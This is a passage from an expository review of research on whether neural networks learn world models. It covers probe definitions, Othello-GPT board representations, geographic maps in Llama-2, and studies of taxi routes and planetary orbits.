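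A network can meet this definition without having done anything interesting, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions.

A world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function could read it directly from the input. If *g* is linear, no linear function *h* of the input can satisfy *h(x) = g(f₁(x))*. Without this condition, a researcher could credit the network with something that was already in its data.

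If we count how often each word appears near every other word in a large collection of text, then compress the counts, the result has directions that roughly correspond to gender or to the relation between a country and its capital. If a network received such counts as input, a probe of its activations might find a model of geography that the network had merely passed along.

As another example, a network trained to predict the next reading from a sensor on a swinging pendulum might appear to have discovered the pendulum's full state when it has only kept its recent inputs. That state consists of two hidden quantities, angle and speed. The sensor measures only the angle, but a few consecutive readings also show how fast the pendulum is moving. In 1981, Floris Takens published a theorem showing that, under mild conditions, 2*n* + 1 consecutive readings of one quantity are enough to reconstruct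 a system with *n* hidden quantities, up to a smooth distortion. For the pendulum, that is five readings.

Comparing linear functions of the input with linear functions of the activations can be unfair if one has many more numbers than the other, because a linear function of more numbers has more parameters to fit. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest using a random function of the same shape as a baseline, much as other researchers use untrained networks.

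A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to output the sentiment, so finding it one layer earlier is unsurprising. OpenAI's network only had to produce the next character, so a representation of sentiment inside it would be emergent. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

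A world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. Let *r* be a judge's rating of the text that the network generates, and let *k* be a function from the model to that rating. The condition is:

*r(f₂(z)) = k(g(z))*

The rating also has to vary between inputs, or a constant would satisfy the equation. The network generated negative text when OpenAI's researchers fixed the neuron at one value and positive text when they fixed it at another. A later study questioned the neuron's role in prediction, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider the study's results unclear.

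The equation should hold for altered activations as well as normal ones. For example, in the toy network that stores *x* twice, the unused copy satisfies the equation in every normal run and fails it only when we alter the activations.

A *causally complete* world model determines the whole output, so that *f₂(z) = k(g(z))*. The sentiment neuron isn't causally complete, because we can't tell whether the next letter is "t" just from knowing that a review is positive. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect to find complete models only in networks that do small artificial tasks, such as adding numbers on a clock face.

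Finally, a *local* world model meets the definition for only some states of the world. The example is from Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, who further trained two language models, BART and T5, on simple stories. Some were transcripts of a text-based game, in which picking up a key might leave a chest empty although no sentence mentions this. Others described people pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. Probes then tried to recover the current state of every object. These are the results for T5:

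| Test | Game | Beakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects with every fact correct | 96.9% | 75.5% |
| The same, best result without a trained language model | 81.8% | 64.9% |
| Situations with every fact correct | 53.8% | 14.3% |

This experiment provides no evidence that the same internal states matter when the models process a news article. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that local models may be the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

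The beaker results also show that the equations rarely hold exactly. A probe that gets three quarters of the beakers right beats the baselines, but it seldom gets every beaker in a situation right. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept an approximate match and let the context determine how close it must be. They treat such results as evidence that the network has a world model, but one that explains only part of its behaviour, and they suggest that rules of thumb may explain the rest.

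### What the definition leaves out

The definition covers the state of the world but not the effects of actions, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg left for future work. Kori and Russo include these effects, along with a measure of how desirable each outcome is. In their example, a robot is at a table with a red block and a blue block. Their definition requires a world model to give *P(next state | current state, action)*, which here is the probability of each new arrangement if the robot pushes the red block to the left. Watching past actions may not be enough to learn these probabilities. If the robot has only ever pushed blocks on a clear table, it can't tell from its records which effects came from pushing and which from the table being clear.

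Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, offer a rival definition that also leaves out actions. They assume that hidden variables *z* produce the data through an invertible function, *x = ψ(z)*. A representation *Φ* learns the world model if it recovers the hidden variables up to some simple transformation *T*:

*Φ(x) = T(z)*

This definition is stricter than the other one because *Φ* must recover all the hidden variables. The sentiment neuron would fail, since one number can't describe everything about a reviewer. But the definition is also looser, because it has no equivalent of the "learned" condition. If the data are *(z, z²)*, a representation that copies the first number passes. The definition also makes the strong assumption that *ψ* is invertible, which implies that the hidden variables can be worked out exactly from the data. That is true of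 an Othello board but not of a reviewer's feelings.

This approach can be used to predict when networks should learn world models. Fitting the data isn't enough to guarantee that a network learns one. For example, if two hidden variables are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, rotating them by 30 degrees gives two new variables with the same distribution, so the data can't show which pair is the original. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that training favours simple functions. They encode every variable as a string of 1s and −1s and measure a function's complexity by its degree, which is the number of variables it multiplies together, so *x₁x₂x₃* has degree 3.

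For a single task, computing the answer directly is provably never more complex than first recovering the hidden variables. With several tasks, recovering the variables once can simplify all of them. Recovering them is simpler overall if the total saving across tasks exceeds *d²*, where *d* is the number of hidden variables. With 10 hidden variables and a saving of 5 per task, this requires more than 20 tasks. The proof assumes that training finds the solution of lowest degree, which real training may not do.

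### A board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known candidate for a world model is in a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current board.

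In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict the next move from a list of squares, such as "D3, C5, …". The researchers gave it no information about the board, the colours or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They trained another network without the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised games.

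The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe did little better on the trained network than on a random one, but a probe that was itself a small neural network did much better. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board non-linearly. A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, a linear probe was almost perfect.

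| Probe | Labels | Network | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | Random | 73.3% |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | Trained | 79.6% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | Random | 74.6% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | Trained | 98.3% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | Trained | 99.6% |

We can see why the labels matter by writing them as numbers. Let *s* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then:

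*colour = s × t*

A linear probe can only add weighted numbers, so it can read *s* and *t* separately but can't multiply them. *s* is useful to the network because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players once one knows whose discs are whose. A result can also depend greatly on the researcher's choice of *M*, since the same activations contain a linear model of one description of the board but not of an equivalent one.

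The network needs to learn little to represent which squares are occupied, because that depends only on whether a square appears in the list of moves. After the network's first attention operation, a probe can already identify occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. The network needs to keep track of captures only to represent the colours of the pieces.

The random network is a weak baseline for these. In Nanda and colleagues' version, it scored about 35%, while always guessing the likeliest state of each square scored 61.8%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a much tougher baseline from a summary of the moves that says who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignores captures. A probe on this summary alone got 80% of squares right with black and white labels and 81% with "mine" and "theirs". Garg then measured how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score a probe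 on the network covers:

*(probe accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)*

The probe for the "mine or theirs" board was 98.6% accurate, which closes about 92% of the gap between the 81% baseline and perfect accuracy. This is strong evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for black and white scored only 74%, below the baseline, so it provides no evidence of this.

**Is it emergent?** The model outputs a score for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. Many boards allow the same moves, because changing the colour of a disc that no legal move depends on leaves the list of moves unchanged. A list of legal moves is therefore not enough to recover the whole board, though the exact scores might contain a little more information.

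To test whether the board representation affects the network's predictions, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had ten legal moves, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12 with the intervention and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

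Nanda and colleagues achieved similar results by adding a probe's direction to the activations. Changing a disc's owner led to 0.10 errors and removing a disc led to 0.02. Without intervention, both figures were about 2.7. Dormant pathways are a less likely explanation here than in studies that search for any direction that changes the output. Nanda and colleagues trained the probe only to read the board, and the network then produced the particular set of moves that the altered board allows. However, they had to edit several layers to get the full effect. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that this is because the activations for earlier moves still contain the original board.

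### Rules of thumb alongside the board

If the network always worked out the board and then used it to find legal moves, the board should be complete before the moves are. Nanda and colleagues tested this by comparing the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, halfway through a game, the legal moves sometimes came first. This happened more often towards the end, when the probes were also less accurate. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

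Late in a game, simpler rules may often be enough to predict legal moves, because few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network might combine the fact that a square is empty with a local pattern, such as the discs around it. But the network still uses its representation of the board, since interventions in the second half of games reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. It may make a rough prediction in its early layers and refine it with the board representation in later ones.

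The board representation in Othello-GPT is therefore causal but probably not causally complete. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg themselves cite it as a mixed case, with a real world model alongside "a variety of brittle heuristics". It is also approximate, since an accuracy of 99.6% per square means about one wrong square in every four boards (64 × 0.004 is about 0.26). *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls the model "accurate-but-imperfect".

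Some local rules are compatible with a world model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to look for neurons that follow simple rules about the game. Suppose that a neuron is active when C4 is empty, D4 is "theirs" and E4 is "mine". C4 is then a legal move, so this is how we would expect a network to use an internal board. If a rule instead works directly from the list of moves, changing the internal board would leave the rule's contribution unchanged. Intervening on the board can therefore distinguish the two kinds of rule, which counting rule-like neurons can't do.

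Later studies have confirmed the main finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the "mine or theirs" board even in a network with one layer. Garg's new probes on the original network in 2026 reached 98.6% accuracy with far less training data, and *MetaOthello* cites comparable results for networks trained on chess. More recent work examines how the network's representation of the board is structured. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate linear probes ignore the distinction between squares and colours. Probing 64 squares with three possible states each gives 192 directions, but doesn't show whether "D4 is mine" and "E4 is mine" have anything in common inside the network, as they would on a board.

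### Maps of places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported similar evidence from Llama-2, a family of general-purpose language models from Meta. They gave the models names of places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They trained other probes to predict dates for historical figures, creative works and news headlines. The probes did well on names left out of their training, and Gurnee and Tegmark described the results as evidence of "the basic ingredients of a world model".

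Li, Viégas and Wattenberg were more cautious. They wrote that more work was needed to show that these maps are learned, because counts of neighbouring words already contain some geographic information. Two studies from 2026 have since done much of that work.

Garg tested how much one can predict from spelling alone, using short sequences of letters in each name. "Iowa's Dallas County", for instance, gives away the state. The table shows the share of the variance in location or date that each method explained (R²):

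| Names | Spelling alone | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Songs, books and films | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For New York, the smaller model did worse than the spelling baseline, and the larger model did no better than the baseline within the margin of error. These results are not good evidence that either model has an internal street map. The world and US maps clearly contain more information than the spelling of the names.

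Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used a different baseline of static word vectors, such as fastText's, which reflect the words that tend to appear near each word. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name predicted locations with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. But the average for "Dallas County" is the same for every Dallas County, so Barenholtz also tried vectors from Wikipedia that each belong to a particular place or person. On the names that these vectors covered, they reached 0.79 for locations and 0.80 for years of death, compared with about 0.9 and 0.82 for Llama-2-7B.

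*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains how text could produce such maps. How often two place names appear together depends mainly on the distance between the places. The paper proves that word vectors trained on such text arrange the places as a curved sheet, and finds that the prediction also holds for larger models.

Whether the maps count as learned depends on what counts as the input. If the input is only the name the model receives, the world and US maps are learned, because neither the letters of "Marseille" nor the order of its tokens gives a latitude, so the model must have acquired the association in training. If the input includes the statistics of the training text, as in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's example of word counts, much of the map was already in the input. The Wikipedia vectors show that one can get most of the way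 to these scores without any layers that process the name in context, although the comparison is unfair to Llama-2 because the vectors come with the right place already identified.

Llama-2 still had an advantage on places. Half of its predictions were within 758 kilometres of the true location, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the Wikipedia vectors. Barenholtz argues that most of this advantage came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average location of each place's country would score 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted latitudes and the true ones was just 0.35.

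That last figure probably understates what the activations contain, because a probe trained on the whole world can reduce its errors most by getting countries right. When Barenholtz removed whatever could be predicted from the country and trained a new probe on what was left, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55. So the activations do contain some information about where places are within a country, although it is far from precise.

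Barenholtz also trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. If Llama-2 had the same directions for latitude and longitude everywhere, a probe should be able to find them from four continents. The predictions were worse than guessing the average location of the test places. The static vectors failed this test too. When periods of history were held out instead, Llama-2's R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19. These failures suggest that the probes rely heavily on signs of a particular region or century. They don't prove that there is no common scale, because a probe with thousands of weights may fit its training places even better with regional clues than with a common scale.

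It is also unclear whether the maps are emergent. A language model's output includes a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens, and each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation. Llama-2-7B has only about 4,000 of these numbers, so one could generally calculate them from the scores. A linear probe could therefore read from the output any map that it can read from the final activation. Probes for places worked best at the 24th of 32 layers, and a map there could still be emergent. Othello-GPT doesn't have this problem, because one can't recover the 512 numbers in its final activation from 60 scores.

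*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted curved maps of US places and of release dates to the activations of Llama-2-7B, and used them to steer the model's behaviour. This suggests that the maps can influence the output, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on them in normal use. In Othello, changing one disc on the model's internal board changed a whole set of predicted legal moves in the way the rules require. An equally demanding test for maps would move one city on the internal map and check whether the model's answers about that city's time zone, neighbours and distance from other cities all changed to match.

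## Judging a world model by what the network learns next

Some researchers use probes and interventions to look for a world model in a network's activations. Others try to infer one from the network's behaviour, especially on tasks that are new to it. For instance, a network with a good model of the solar system should need only a few examples to learn to answer new questions about planets.

### Valid directions, impossible map

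In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, and 97% of the routes it produced between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. Nearly all its turns were legal, and a linear probe recovered its current intersection with 91% accuracy.

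The network did much worse when the researchers compared two routes to the same intersection. The legal ways to continue from an intersection to a destination don't depend on how the taxi reached the intersection, so a network that tracks its position should allow the same continuations after both routes. This network scored only 0.10 out of 1. Forcing detours by replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced the share of valid journeys from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The maps that the researchers drew from the networks' directions contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would need flyovers.

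Checking whether each next move is legal would have missed all this. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to show how weak that check can be. In their version, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The training data made a large difference. A network trained on random walks through the city, instead of shortest routes, still completed 97% of its journeys when random turns replaced half of the turns it chose.

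### The inductive bias probe

These tests examine a network on the task it was trained for. A year later, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test of how a network learns a new task, called an inductive bias probe. Unlike other probes, it doesn't read activations. Many rules fit any small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of those rules over others. A network that has learned a world model should favour rules that depend on the state of that world.

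The test has five steps:

1. Propose a world model, which is a function *φ* that assigns each input *x* to a state *φ(x)*. In Othello, it assigns each list of moves to a board.
2. Invent a small dataset that is consistent with this model. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and give every input in that state the same label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on the dataset, which means continuing its training so that it predicts these labels.
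4. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
5. Repeat the process with new random labels and a fresh copy. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

The labels are arbitrary, so there is no correct answer for a state that the dataset leaves out. Instead of measuring accuracy, the researchers compare predictions for pairs of inputs. Let *m_D(x)* be the prediction for *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. The two scores are averages over datasets and pairs:

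*R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )*

*D-IB = P( m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′) given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )*

R-IB measures how often inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB measures how often inputs in different states get different predictions.

For example, suppose that a counter starts at position 1 on a line, and that R moves it one place to the right and L one place to the left. The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR and RRRL both end at position 3. Here are some made-up predictions for these four inputs:

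| Labels for positions 2 and 3 | R | RRL | RR | RRRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row has two pairs of inputs in the same state, for a total of eight. The predictions match in six of them, so R-IB is 6/8 = 0.75. Each row also has four pairs in different states, for a total of 16. The predictions differ in eight of them, so D-IB is 8/16 = 0.5.

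A network that always answered 1 would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, so the test needs both scores. Even a perfect learner would have a D-IB of 0.5 here, because random labels give two states the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

### Planets without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues take their main example from the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict the planets' motion by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton's laws explained those ellipses and also applied to many other problems. The researchers ask whether a network that can predict orbits has made the same advance from Kepler to Newton.

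They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

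In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers invented 100 datasets in which the output was a weighted sum of these quantities, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. Since the outputs were no longer just 0 or 1, they measured how far apart the predictions for two inputs were:

*difference(x, x′) = average over datasets of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²*

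They did the same for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. If the network had extrapolated from the state, the differences between its predictions would have matched the oracle's. Instead, it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

The next test used gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as:

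*F = G m₁m₂ / r²*

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the planet and its star, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and described its predictions using symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies:

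| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
| --- | --- |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The network probably doesn't compute any of these formulas. This kind of search always returns a formula, even when no simple law describes the predictions, and getting odd formulas that change from sample to sample suggests that no such law exists here. The search can find the right law when there is one, since it recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

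The comparison with the oracle is not entirely fair. In the simulation, a planet's path doesn't depend on its own mass, but the force on it does. So the network can't work out *m₁* from the path, whereas the oracle receives it directly. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motion reveals both masses. The search again found a wrong law, *F ∝ m₁ / e^r*.

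Three leading language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly did poorly on a smaller version of the task. The researchers gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the remaining forces. These models are trained on a lot of text about Newton's law, so their difficulty may be in recognising that the law applies.

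### Lattices and Othello

The counter on a line is a small version of what Vafa and colleagues call a lattice. They trained five kinds of network on lattices with two to five positions, and every network learned to choose legal moves. Inductive bias scores were high with two positions but fell with more positions. With five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

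They ran the same test on Othello, where every network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time. They also ran it on untrained networks for comparison. The last column below shows how well each network learned a separate task, judging whether the board has more black or white discs.

| Network | Othello training | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on the disc task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
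| RNN | No | 0.23 | 0.99 | 75.5% |
| RNN | Yes | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2% |
| Transformer | No | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Transformer | Yes | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2 | No | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2 | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0% |

The transformer's results cast doubt on Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the networks do not use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. Learning Othello left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB, yet made it far better at learning a new fact about the board. The researchers report that networks with better inductive bias scores also did better on such tasks, but they give only the size of the correlations. Correlations calculated from their published figures for all ten networks match the reported sizes but are negative, so higher scores went with worse performance. One reason is that a network can get a high D-IB by guessing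 almost at random, as the untrained RNN seems to do.

The researchers' explanation that the networks favour legal moves over the full board is more convincing. A network that only has to predict legal moves can confuse boards that allow the same ones and still be right. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones, and all the other networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to write out the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

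These results are compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT has an internal board and uses it to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues had themselves found in 2024 that a network trained on random Othello games treated different move sequences leading to the same board alike, although one trained on championship games did not. A network can rely on a board for its original task even if fine-tuning on 100 arbitrary labels builds more easily on some other pattern. The Othello test was also narrow, because all its inputs came from 210 ten-move openings.

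### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trace the failure on orbits to the format of the coordinates. The original network began training with an unrelated random list of numbers for each of the 7,000 bins, so the lists for neighbouring bins were no more alike than the lists for distant ones. After training, a linear probe recovered each bin's coordinate from its learned list with an R² of about 0.86. On this internal map of positions, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds, which makes it hard to work out the distances that force depends on.

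In smaller experiments on a wave in one dimension, the map improved with more data and fewer bins. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the results followed:

*1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15*

Doubling the number of bins therefore required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates themselves, but small errors then build up as it predicts one position after another, until the planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, this version beat the one with bins at every amount of data they tried.

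Good predictions still didn't make the network Newtonian. What it encoded depended on how many earlier positions it could see:

| Positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to do roughly what Kepler did, fitting an ellipse to the path and continuing along it. With two, it has little path to fit, but it has enough information to apply Newton's laws. If the time between positions, *Δt*, is short, then:

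*next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration*

The acceleration depends only on where the planet is now, so nothing earlier is needed.

The same equation is a reason for caution about the probes. It makes acceleration approximately a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe might calculate the horizontal and vertical components of the force from positions that the network encodes anyway. A probe also accurately recovered the strength of the force, which is better evidence because the strength is not a weighted sum of positions.

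Liu and colleagues show that ordinary transformers can learn to encode gravitational force from orbits. They agree that the original network failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. They didn't run the inductive bias probe on their new networks, so we don't know whether those networks would apply Newton's law to an unfamiliar task. Their setting was also easier, with the same star mass in every simulation and a single time interval. And restricting the network to two positions builds in an important part of Newtonian mechanics, that only the immediate past matters.

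The Keplerian network also made more accurate long-range predictions, so no one would have preferred the Newtonian one for its predictive success. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse, together with the planet's position and direction of travel, determines its velocity. The two descriptions therefore contain the same information, but they make different questions easy to answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with Newton's description would perform better in radically new situations, but they did not test this.

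### When fine-tuning changes the answer

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the fine-tuning instead. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of predicting the force on 50 new sets of orbits:

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
| --- | --- |
| Linear model of the raw coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
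| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning the whole network weakened its encoding of speed and distance but not of mass. The fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, and Internò and colleagues think this made the network more likely to lose what it had learned about orbits in general.

Their result also weakens Liu and colleagues' explanation. The linear probe did best in a late layer, so later layers can encode force well even if the network's input lists form a poor map. Still, the probe's predictions only approximated Newton's law. The formula that best fit them was *0.1/r²* plus a leftover expression involving sines.

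The high correlation shows that the network encodes information about force, but not that it favours Newton's law. Internò and colleagues used 10,000 examples to train the probe to predict force, whereas Vafa and colleagues wanted to know which rule the network would adopt from limited data. But if fine-tuning one layer gives a correlation of 0.65 and fine-tuning all of them gives 0.05, an inductive bias score depends heavily on the fine-tuning procedure as well as on the network.

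Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had been trained to simulate a supernova but did it badly. Linear probes' estimates of the supernova's energy had a correlation of at most about 0.2 with the true values, while estimates from a network that was fine-tuned in full reached 0.71. That network had presumably learned to estimate the energy from the fine-tuning data.

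### A theorem about capable agents

The orbit results suggest that a network can succeed at one task without a model that transfers to others. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that success at a wide enough range of goals does require a model. Their "world model" is the kind used for planning, an estimate of *P(s′ | s, a)*, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The theorem makes these assumptions:

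- **The environment** has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, the probabilities never change, and the agent can see the whole state.
- **The agent** receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness.
- **The goals** can combine up to *n* subgoals in sequence, where *n* is greater than 1, and can offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer".
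- **The success rate** for every such goal is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible rate.

It is then possible to calculate an estimate *P̂* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

*|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

Suppose an action works 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 11 subgoals, the estimate is within 0.19 of the true probability. With 101 subgoals, it is within 0.06.

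The proof relies on how the agent chooses between bets. For example, a robot that will push a sticky door ten times can commit to the goal that the door opens at most *k* times or the goal that it opens more than *k* times. If the door opens 80% of the time, "at most 7" has a 32% chance of success and "at most 8" has a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" when *k* reaches 8, and we can infer from the switch that the probability is about 8/10. An agent whose choices didn't reflect this probability would pick the worse goal too often.

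Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state, and showed that a narrower set of goals is enough.

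The main theorem requires an agent to be competent at a range of goals. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at goals about the very next state without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. The taxi network's failures after detours show that it lacked this general competence, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem.

Even agents with built-in world models can succeed at a single task when those models are poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied three such systems on simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. They compared the internal state each system predicted after a series of actions with the state it computed from what actually happened. Some systems earned high rewards even though the two states differed greatly. In one system, they removed the components that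 had learned to choose actions and estimate rewards, and planned with the world model alone. Rewards fell sharply where the model's predictions were poor, so the removed components had evidently been compensating for the model.

### What each approach can miss

The theorem applies to any agent that meets its conditions, even an enormous table that lists the right action for every history and goal. Such a table would "contain" a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because one could work out the probabilities from its entries. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, by contrast, saw no point in attributing a model of tic-tac-toe to a table of positions. Like a successful probe, the theorem shows that information can be recovered. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it shows only that the agent's choices encode the model, not that the agent plans with it.

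A lookup table could also pass any test of legal moves or valid routes if it covered all the test cases. The inductive bias probe is harder to pass this way, because a table of old answers has no entries for a newly invented task. But a good score still wouldn't show which internal states were responsible, and a bad score may be due to the fine-tuning.

Ordinary probes have the opposite weakness. Vafa and colleagues point out that several descriptions of the state may be recoverable from the same activations, and a probe doesn't show which one the network relies on. In Liu and colleagues' network with 100 positions, for example, a researcher who looked only for force would have found it with an R² of about 0.9 and might have called the network Newtonian, missing that it encoded the ellipse much more accurately. The inductive bias probe depends only on whether two inputs share a state, so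 unlike a linear probe, it gives the same result whether the researcher labels discs as black and white or as "mine" and "theirs".

Interventions could help settle the dispute about orbits, but none of the three orbit studies tried them. Researchers could double the force encoded in a network and check whether the predicted path bends twice as sharply, then change the encoded ellipse and check whether the predicted path follows the new one. Separately, fine-tuning the same network on a new task would test whether it can apply what it uses for prediction to anything else.

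## When a network knows a fact

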